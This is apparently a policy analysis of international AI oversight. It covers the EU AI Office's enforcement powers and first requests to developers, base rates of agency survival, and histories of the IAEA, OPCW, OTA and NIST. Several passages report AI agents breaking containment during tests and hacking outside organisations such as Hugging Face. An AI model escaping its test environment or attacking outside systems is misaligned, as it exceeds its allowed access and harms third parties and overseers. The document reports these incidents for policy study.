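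The UN panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. That probably made the panel easier to create, but governments can ignore its conclusions with few consequences. The International AI Safety Report has no more authority than the panel's reports, and its secretariat depends on continued British support.

The United States could withhold its support from both panels without stopping either, because neither needs American permission to review published research.

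## Does the EU AI Office do better with legal powers?

Unlike the AI safety institutes, the EU AI Office can order a developer to hand over documents or open a model to testing, and a developer that refuses risks a large fine. Since those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Office has sent questions to more than 30 companies. It has not yet fined anyone, and there is no public sign that it has compelled access to a model. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers the incidents the Office most wants to investigate, in which AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests.

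### A regulator inside the European Commission

The Office opened in 2024 within the European Commission, the EU's executive. It is part of the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, under Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. It belongs to the Network, like the national institutes. But its main task is to enforce the EU's 2024 AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) on the EU market.

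The AI Office is the nearest existing example of many countries sharing one regulator for frontier AI. A national institute advises one government, and an intergovernmental body usually deals with states, which then decide how to apply its rules to their own companies. The AI Office deals with companies directly. It is part of the European Commission, a supranational body to which the 27 member states have delegated this task. The Commission's decisions bind a Californian company that sells in the EU, and no national parliament has to vote on them.

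Only the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model, so a developer gains nothing by settling in a lenient country. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this arrangement with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce, some of them with too few staff.

The Office, however, is part of the European Commission rather than an independent agency. The commissioners who decide on a fine also run the EU's trade policy, so they can take the risk of American tariffs into account in a case against an American developer.

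### What developers have had to do since 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. Every developer has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model may pose "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks.

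The year without enforcement gives some idea of how much an unenforced duty achieves. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had published only broad descriptions of their training data, while Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, had filled in detailed templates. Some developers may have thought their models were still in a grace period, but large companies evidently felt little urgency.

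### From a request to a fine

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly strong powers:

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, training-data summaries and other evidence of compliance | More than 30 companies questioned |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | None |
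| Require measures (Article 93) | Order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

If the Office suspected that a model gave too much help to hackers, it would first ask for the developer's own test results. If the answers were inadequate, or if the Office's scientific advisers issued a formal alert, it could evaluate the model itself. Christoph notes that the Office can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. That access might even extend to the model's weights.

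If the evaluation confirmed the danger, the Commission could order the developer to fix it. The developer might offer a remedy first, such as stricter filters, and the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the matter. EU competition officials have long settled cases this way. As a last resort, the Commission could have the model taken off the market.

The fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Companies can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

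None of these powers requires a developer to wait for the Office's approval before releasing a model. The Office also usually reads documents before it tests, which suits an investigation better than pre-deployment testing, where an institute may have only days. A voluntary tester on good terms with the developer could finish before the Office received its first reply.

### The code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties in general terms, and a separate code of practice explains how a developer can meet them. Independent experts chosen by the Commission drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. Signing it is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can try to show in some other way that it obeys the law.

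Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail.

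The safety chapter applies only to models that may pose systemic risks. A signatory has to write down how it will identify and measure the main dangers, and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It gives the Office a report on each new model around the time of release. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, which can be as short as two days when a model disrupts critical infrastructure. It often has to bring in outside evaluators, but not, for example, when a new model is no riskier than one that evaluators have already examined.

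Like the White House pact of September 2026, the code lets companies choose their own evaluators. But the EU has a regulator that can ask whether the evaluation was good enough and fine the company if its risk assessment does not meet the law's requirements.

The drafting was also quick by international standards. The ten members of the Network took about twice as long to agree on a non-binding technical guide. The EU's experts had a legal deadline, which they missed by about two months, and no single government could veto their text.

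### The first requests

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when its new powers took effect. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 31 July 2026) reported that officials were discussing the Hugging Face hack and the incidents in Anthropic's tests.

In August the Commission sent its first formal questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It did not name them. Virkkunen said some developers had received no questions about security because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

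Starting with so many companies was sensible because it let the Office compare their answers, and no company could treat its letter as an accusation. Virkkunen later listed the main subjects as security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's questions on security included whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

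The Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that outside scientists contributed some of the questions.

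Being able to ask a company about every incident is a clear advance on what the institutes can do. An institute learns about an incident only if it happens during the institute's own tests or the company chooses to report it. The EU's advisers had warned that many incidents might be going unreported. A company that leaves one out of its answer now risks a fine for misleading the Commission. The US Federal Trade Commission can also demand incident records, but it has no team of its own to test frontier models.

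Both companies replied. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of them, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. The public therefore can't tell whether the companies answered more fully under legal pressure than they had voluntarily.

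Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found a violation, and a decision could take years. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened a case against X, the social network, within months of that law taking effect but fined no platform in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. On that timetable, OpenAI and Anthropic would replace the models involved many times before a decision.

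### Does the law cover a failed test?

The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8) of the AI Act. As quoted by Apollo Research, it says the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. According to the preamble, the Act should support innovation and respect scientific freedom. The drafters did not want researchers to have to follow product rules for experiments that might never become products.

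Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He said it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service.

An unnamed Commission official interpreted the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the law during testing but that the law would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official argued that OpenAI's agent did this when it attacked Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

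The comparison makes sense as policy, because a hacked customer suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. The Act's text supports it less clearly, because the exemption depends on the model's stage of development, not on who is harmed. Article 2(8) excludes tests in "real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase fits a planned trial with real users better than an accident.

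The official's argument is weaker in Anthropic's cases, because a configuration error had already connected the tests to the internet. The Commission would need to argue that a model's use of that connection counts as an "escape".

Two other arguments depend less on that word. Apollo Research sees a case for applying the AI Act as soon as a company starts using a model internally, which would cover much of the time before a public release. This argument would help only if the company was already using the model for its own work when the incident happened. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. This is probably the stronger argument, because it is about how the company manages risk rather than the failed test. Even so, a judge would have to accept that the duty to assess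 risks begins before the exemption ends.

Timing could also complicate enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet issue fines. Their lawyers will probably argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August.

If the Commission loses this dispute, the regulator with the strongest powers over frontier models will have no authority over the stage at which some of the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. The drafters of an international agreement could avoid this problem by making its duties start when a developer trains a model of a certain capability, even if the developer never sells it.

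### Can the Office use its powers?

A legal right to test AI models is of little use without staff who can test them. Shortly before enforcement began, the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most people in that unit had technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people, still fewer than the UK institute's technical staff alone.

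The Office also has more to do. It checks copyright policies and training summaries, and enforces rules on chatbots and AI-generated images when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

Outside experts fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for roughly €9 million of technical help evaluating models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and a panel of 60 independent experts whose formal alerts can trigger an evaluation.

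The panel is an interesting model for a body with many members. The European Commission allows at most three experts from any one country and appoints them as individuals, who sign a declaration of confidentiality. The experts include two Americans, a Chinese researcher and Yoshua Bengio. Such a mixed group would have difficulty examining a restricted American model for the Office. The US order of June 2026, for example, would have denied most of them access despite their signed declarations.

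The Office has little record of testing models itself. It has run hacking tests on open-weight models with other members of the Network, but there is no public account of it testing a frontier model before release.

The AI Office also did worse than the UK institute at getting access to Mythos Preview. The UK institute had the model in April, but the EU had to keep asking until June, even though its powers were due to take effect in August. At one point Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to one of its new models.

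British officials had a relationship with the company, and their testers produced results it found useful. That spring, these mattered more than a legal power due to start in a few months. The comparison is a weaker guide to what would happen now, because the Commission can threaten a fine.

But even now, the power would not cover every dangerous model. The AI Act probably does not apply to a model that nobody offers in the EU, as was the case with Mythos 5.1 at first, and a threat to ban such a model from the European market would have no effect. If the US government again forbade a company to share a model that was on sale in Europe, the company would have to choose between breaking American export rules and paying a European fine. Most American companies would probably obey the US government, which can act against them within hours.

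### Pressure to soften the rules

In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties for the developers of general-purpose AI models and preferred self-regulation. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule the next month.

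Other parts of the law were delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. TechStory reports that the deal moved several deadlines for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, to late 2027 and 2028. It left the timetable for general-purpose models unchanged. This may be because the general-purpose rules affect a few very large developers, most of them foreign, whereas thousands of European businesses use high-risk systems. The alarm over Mythos that spring would also have made a delay hard to defend.

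Washington puts pressure on the EU through trade. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google $1 billion under its digital competition rules, and Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. The threat did not stop the Commission from sending its first AI requests for information only weeks later. Fining an American AI developer would be harder, because Trump could retaliate against European carmakers or farmers who have nothing to do with AI.

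AI developers have become more open to regulation. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slowdown. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen then promised to bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them slow frontier development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). The developers' openness makes cooperation easier, but it could also make the Commission reluctant to open a case against companies it wants to work with.

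### What could a global body copy?

The Office's powers depend on three things that a global body would probably lack. The first is a market of about 450 million people, which gives foreign developers a reason to obey. The second is law that binds companies directly, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for 27 parliaments to act on each decision. The third is a court whose judgments EU members accept, which lets a company contest a fine without its government turning the case into a diplomatic dispute.

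Market power would be the easiest to imitate. Countries could agree to refuse models whose developers had not cooperated with an international tester, much as Robert Trager and colleagues proposed for uncertified jurisdictions. A group that included the EU, Britain, Japan and India would be too large a market for most developers to ignore. It would still have little influence over a model that an American company offered only to American customers.

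Direct legal force would be much harder to obtain. Outside the EU, most states would have to pass their own laws before a foreign inspector could demand a company's files. The EU already had a parliament, a court and decades of practice in regulating companies together, yet it still took more than five years to get from the Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, to the start of enforcement. A global agreement could well take longer, and its members would have less in common.

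An international body could adopt other features of the European system more easily. It could have independent experts draft its standards, limit the number of advisers from each country and ask every developer the same basic questions. It could also copy the Commission's confidential channel for whistleblowers. Employees could report hidden accidents without a treaty, although member states would need to protect them from dismissal or prosecution.

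An international body could also rely on the Office. The Commission can demand incident records that developers would not give to a voluntary institute, while the UK institute has more experience of testing unreleased models. If the EU's confidentiality rules allowed the Commission to share what it learns, an international body could combine that information with the UK institute's testing without compelling any company itself. The American government could still object, but it would have to raise the objection with the EU, and American developers want to keep their access to the EU market.

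## How did earlier technical agencies fare in their first years?

Most public bodies survive their first three years, including many that later close or stop doing useful work. The British and American AI institutes reached that age in November 2026, so their survival is weak evidence that they will last. Earlier technical agencies also changed greatly after their third year. The International Atomic Energy Agency looked feeble after three years but later became the world's nuclear inspectorate. The chemical weapons inspectorate looked secure at the same age, but its member states dismissed its head two years later.

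### Base rates and comparison groups

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. If 20 out of 100 similar agencies closed within ten years, 20% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that a new one will do the same, before anyone considers its particular strengths. Deciding which agencies are similar is harder. The UK institute is a government office, a testing laboratory, a body without a statute and a response to public alarm. Each description suggests a different comparison group, with a different rate of closure.

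Research on American agencies shows how much this choice matters. Of the 175 federal agencies that Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) listed for 1923, 27 (about 15%) had gone by 1973. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of that period. The article gives this share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

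The gap between the annual rates is even wider. By Kaufman's figures, roughly 0.3% of agencies closed each year. Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years and 251 of them closed, a rate of 3.8% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's.

Most of this disagreement comes from which agencies Kaufman's lists could include. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither list, so Kaufman's method missed short-lived agencies like it. Kaufman also counted only agencies inside the executive departments, which Lewis suspects last longer than independent ones. Many of the agencies Kaufman counted carried out core functions of the state, and Kaufman admitted that the selection favoured continuity, as Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*.

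Boin and colleagues examined the 63 federal bodies that Franklin Roosevelt's government set up between 1933 and 1936 to deal with the Depression. Kaufman's lists had largely left these bodies out. Nineteen of them lasted five years or less, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Those that Congress created by law had lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the rest.

The answer also depends partly on what counts as closing. Lewis counts an agency as closed if it lost its name, location and functions, even if some of its staff carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department. By Lewis's rule the US AI institute is still open, because it has never left NIST, though it has changed its name twice and its remit once.

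Kaufman's rate is a reasonable guide for agencies that have already lasted a long time, but Lewis's is better for a new agency. Lewis also found that an agency's yearly risk of closure rises by about two-thirds when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created, and that agencies with a statute are about half as likely to close as those without. Part of the second difference may arise because Congress writes statutes for work it already cares about. The US institute has had both disadvantages since January 2025.

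Agencies can also close under a friendly government. Boin and colleagues calculated that 83% of the defunct New Deal bodies closed while Democrats, Roosevelt's own party, controlled both the presidency and Congress. Many had dealt with an emergency that was over. An AI safety institute founded in a moment of alarm could likewise lose its supporters' interest once the alarm fades.

### How often do international bodies die?

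International organisations are less permanent than their reputation suggests. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental bodies founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed in 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average. But it was unusual for a body to end early, and only 47, or 8% of all those founded, did so within ten years of their founding.

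Technical and scientific bodies disappeared less often than others. Of the bodies that existed when the First World War began, two of the 19 technical ones and both of the security ones did not survive the war and its aftermath, although these numbers are small. The survivors included the International Telecommunication Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which provided standards that governments needed regardless of who won.

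An AI testing body would resemble the weights and measures bureau if its members set it up to measure what models can do. If they saw it as a way to limit each other's military power, it would be more like a security organisation, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that those tend to end without a replacement when relations between their members change.

Researchers disagree about what else helps organisations survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that bodies with many members and worldwide membership lasted longer, though this may be partly because successful bodies attract members. Debre and Dijkstra (2020) analysed 150 organisations and found that only the size of the secretariat (the permanent staff) clearly explained which ones survived. Bodies with large staffs coped better with outside pressure.

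*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) found that in 21 of 26 cases where a major organisation ended, a successor took over legal arrangements or assets. The UN High Commissioner for Refugees, for instance, succeeded the International Refugee Organization. An assessment of whether international testing of AI would last should therefore consider whether the work could continue under a successor, as well as whether the original organisation would survive.

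| Study | Comparison group | Closures | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies that existed in 1923 | 27 by 1973 | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created from 1946 to 1997 | 251 by the end of 1997 | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies created from 1933 to 1936 | 47 by 2007 | 2.5% |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 intergovernmental bodies founded from 1815 to 2005 | 218 by 2015 | 0.9% in the first ten years |

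At these rates, between 89% and 99% of new bodies would reach their third birthday.

### Organisations that exist but do little

Counting closures misses organisations that still formally exist but have stopped achieving anything, which Gray (2018) calls zombies in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*. Gray studied 70 international economic organisations over the period 1948–2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as zombies and 10% as dead.

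Gray classified an organisation as dead in any year when it was missing from a yearbook that records such organisations' meetings, or was listed there as inactive. For the rest, Gray compared trade among the members with what a standard economic model would predict from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they shared a border, language or colonial past. Gray classified an organisation as a zombie if its members met but traded less than predicted.

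This is a rough measure, since trade depends on many things that a secretariat can't control. It can also miss useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, made little progress on free trade but from 1990 built up a respected peacekeeping operation. The 38% figure for zombies may therefore be too high, but even if the true share were half that, they would still outnumber dead organisations.

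Gray found that organisations were more likely to survive if their staff could act independently of member states and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. CARICOM, the Caribbean trade body, put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous. As Guyana became poorer and more violent, the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. An international AI tester would compete for staff with the richest companies in the world, so choosing a site to please a member state could seriously hurt recruitment.

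A zombie AI institute would hold meetings and publish guidance, but it would test only models that were already public, or no longer have anyone able to test them well. In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. The end of the US institute's public reports on models would look like decline by that standard. But much of its work is private, so outsiders could mistake an active institute for a zombie, or the reverse.

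### What three years of survival can show

Suppose a fragile body has a 10% chance of closing each year and a durable one has a 2% chance. The fragile body then has a 73% chance of surviving three years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the durable body has a 94% chance (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98).

Dividing 0.94 by 0.73 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. (A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.) Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the body is durable at 56%, barely more than before. It takes much longer for survival to become strong evidence:

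| Years survived | Probability if fragile | Probability if durable | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is durable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 5.5 | 85% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 12.9 | 93% |

An early closure would have been stronger evidence than survival is. A fragile body has a 27% chance of closing within three years and a durable one a 6% chance, a ratio of 4.6. Sceptics who expected the institutes to collapse quickly were wrong, but the institutes' survival is only weak evidence that they are durable.

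The calculation assumes that the risk of closure is the same every year, but it probably isn't. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data on American agencies and found that the risk starts low, peaks about five years after creation and then declines. They argue that politicians learn about a new agency slowly, because it rarely makes the news unless something goes wrong. Closing an agency is also expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have seen enough to be sure. If even fragile agencies are fairly safe at first, three years of survival is weaker evidence of durability than the ratio of 1.3 suggests.

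The British and American institutes will reach their fifth anniversaries in November 2028, the month of the next US presidential election. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029.

Surviving a serious threat is better evidence of durability than surviving quiet years. If a hostile new government closed half of all fragile bodies and a tenth of durable ones, a durable body would be 1.8 times as likely to survive as a fragile one. The US institute went through something like this in 2025, so its survival is somewhat stronger evidence than the British institute's, although it came out in worse condition.

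The four agencies below are well known partly because of the dramatic things that happened to them, so they are not a random sample, and we can't use them to estimate how often agencies grow or fail. Their histories do show how wrong a sensible observer could have been about them at year three.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. President Eisenhower had proposed it four years earlier as a bank that would collect nuclear material from the nuclear powers and supply it to other countries for peaceful use.

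By 1960 the bank had achieved almost nothing. The United States and other suppliers preferred to sell reactors and fuel through their own agreements and to check for themselves how buyers used them. The IAEA had hardly begun to apply safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to reveal whether a country is diverting material to weapons, and the Soviet Union and India were suspicious of them. Its first general safeguards rules followed in 1961 and covered only small reactors. An observer after three years would probably have dismissed the IAEA as a minor office for technical aid.

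The IAEA's fortunes changed with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. This gave the agency a large legal task. The United States and the Soviet Union, the world's two strongest countries, supported that work because by then both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

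A serious weakness in the system became obvious after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors had regularly visited its main nuclear site to check the material it declared. They missed a large secret weapons programme, which Iraq ran partly in other buildings at the same site. Someone who judged the agency in 1990 by its clean inspection reports would have been as mistaken as the pessimist of 1960.

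Governments responded by giving the inspectors more power. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. Most countries have accepted it, but it is still optional.

### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had a far stronger start. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, gave it the right to inspect chemical plants and weapons stores from its first day. By its third anniversary it had carried out hundreds of inspections, and many more states had joined. In May 2000 the members unanimously gave its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second term, a year before his first ended. To an observer at the time,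 the organisation would have looked successful and Bustani's position secure.

Less than two years later, the United States set out to remove Bustani. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, because OPCW inspections there would have weakened the case for war. The United States was the largest contributor to the budget, and the organisation was already short of money. In April 2002 the member states dismissed him at a special session by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

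This weakens one argument for an international AI body, that no single government could easily remove its director. The United States needed several months and the votes of 47 other states, which was harder than dropping Collin Burns from the US institute in four days. But the United States still succeeded, and nearly half of the states present did not take a side.

The OPCW recovered. It oversaw the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons after a nerve agent attack near Damascus in 2013, and won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. In 2018 its members gave it the power to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, despite Russian opposition. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles under OPCW supervision. Yet in the decades since the convention took effect, no member has used its most intrusive tool, a short-notice "challenge inspection"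 of a suspected violator.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, and the office began work in 1974. Its governing board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but some Republicans complained that the office served the interests of Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading Democrat on the board. The OTA was still trying to establish itself at year three, whether one counts from 1972 or 1974, so that may have been too early to judge it.

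The Office of Technology Assessment lasted two more decades and built a strong reputation for thorough, balanced reports, about 750 in all. Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections and stopped its funding in 1995, which their leaders presented as a way to cut Congress's own spending. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans also resented the office for moving into subjects outside its original remit, such as health care. The Democratic majority had tolerated this expansion, so the risk it posed to the office became clear only after Republicans took control.

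Congress never repealed the office's founding law. In legal terms the OTA arguably still exists, without staff, money or premises.

Lewis recounts that the same Congress also targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. It closed the Bureau of Mines, merged most of the National Biological Service into the US Geological Survey, and kept the Geological Survey, which dates from 1879. Boin and colleagues add that the Bureau of Mines closed within three months and that more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. The Bureau was over 80 years old, so long survival, which counts as strong evidence in the calculation above, does not guarantee that an agency will last.

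### The National Bureau of Standards

In 1901, Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards to maintain accurate weights and measures. The bureau is now called NIST and is the parent of the US AI institute. In February 1904, a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore. Fire crews came from other cities to help, but many of their hoses didn't fit the local hydrants. The bureau later collected more than 600 variations of hose coupling and helped develop a national standard. It was still a small laboratory in 1904, but its job was obviously useful, so there was good reason to expect it to grow, and it did.

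The bureau faced its hardest political test half a century later. Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, sold a powder called AD-X2 that was supposed to make car batteries last longer. TIME reported in 1953 that the bureau had tested it three times and found it worthless each time. That spring Sinclair Weeks, commerce secretary in the new Eisenhower administration, dismissed the bureau's director, Allen Astin. Weeks complained that the tests had not been "sufficiently objective" and suggested that the bureau was unfriendly to small business.

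Scientists reacted angrily to the dismissal, and more than a dozen organisations condemned it, according to *Science under Fire* (Martin, 2025). On 1 May, Astin defended the bureau's work before some 500 physicists at a meeting of the American Physical Society (APS News, *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science*, 2024). TIME reported that after protests and threats of resignation, Weeks first kept Astin on for a few months and then abandoned the dismissal. That December, *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* in Physics Today reported that an independent committee of 11 scientists had judged the bureau's tests "excellent" and the additive "without merit". Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

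NIST's history of such disputes, *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, compares Astin's case with another and finds that both began because the public could read the test results. Publication also helped Astin survive the dispute, because the committee could examine a specific finding about a product that anyone could buy, and other laboratories could repeat the tests.

The US AI institute would find this defence harder to use. Officials stopped its reports in 2026 without having to dispute a particular result or dismiss anyone for it. Scientists could object to the secrecy, but they had no suppressed finding to check, and outside laboratories can't repeat tests on unreleased models without the developers' permission.

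### What came before growth or decline

All four agencies had a legal basis by year three, so the lack of one can't explain their later troubles. The law still mattered for what it required of others. The IAEA grew when a treaty required states to accept its inspectors. The OTA's statute gave it a board and a mission but did not oblige Congress to read its reports or pay for them.

Crises helped the agencies that had a practical answer. Baltimore needed hose couplings that fitted, and after the attack near Damascus governments needed experts who could account for Syria's weapons. In Iraq the IAEA gained new powers even though the crisis had exposed its own failure, because the states that wanted inspections had no other inspectorate. Other agencies have fared worse. Carpenter and Lewis point to the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after many of the savings institutions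 it regulated failed. Congress could divide the board's work among other agencies. The UK institute's testing accident of July 2026 was also a visible failure, but the government gave the institute more money three months later, probably in part because it had nobody else with the same experience.

Dependable funding is harder to secure than a founding law. The OTA relied on Congress alone for its funding and closed within a year of Congress changing party control. The IAEA and the OPCW collect compulsory dues from all their members, which spreads the risk, but the OPCW's experience in 2002 shows how much influence the largest contributor can have. Funding can also end without a vote. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 48 of the 218 defunct international bodies, or 22%, faded away, in some cases after states stopped contributing funds or staff.

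An agency seems best protected when it produces something people would have to replace. Manufacturers needed the Bureau of Standards' measurements, and members of the nuclear treaty needed the IAEA's inspections to show they were keeping their promises. Members of Congress often valued the OTA's reports, but they could pass laws without them. The AI institutes are somewhere in between. Other evaluators rely on Britain's Inspect software, and developers have fixed flaws that government testers found. But companies can still sell models, and governments can let them into their markets, without an institute's verdict.

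## How far can one argue from national institutes to an intergovernmental body?

The institutes' record is fairly good evidence that an intergovernmental body could measure what AI models can do. It is weak evidence about whether such a body could inspect data centres or enforce rules, because no institute has tried either. Even the evidence on measurement comes mostly from two institutes that depend on the same developers, and a body run by many governments would differ from both.

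### Seven differences

| Difference | National institute | Intergovernmental body | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction over developers | The US government can give most frontier developers orders, but other governments have less power over them | None of its own | Worse off than the US institute, about level with the British one |
| Legal standing | Voluntary agreements | Possibly a treaty right of access | Helps if host states honour the right |
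| Rival states | None inside the institute | Possibly both the United States and China | Hurts access to American models, could open Chinese ones |
| Secrecy | One government controls who sees the findings | Many governments want to see them | Hurts |
| Funders | One treasury | Many treasuries | Helps, unless one of them pays most of the bill |
| Voting rules | A minister can decide alone | Members have to agree | Protects the body but slows it down |
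| Staff nationality | One government recruits and vets the staff | Staff from many countries | Helps with languages and trust, hurts access to restricted models |

On jurisdiction, Britain is a much better guide than the United States. Like an international body, the UK institute cannot give orders to Californian companies, yet it has tested many of their models. Chesterman argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that nobody can design such institutions without asking who holds power. States control markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, while a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. If that is right, a treaty among governments would solve only part of the problem, because developers would still need a reason to cooperate well.

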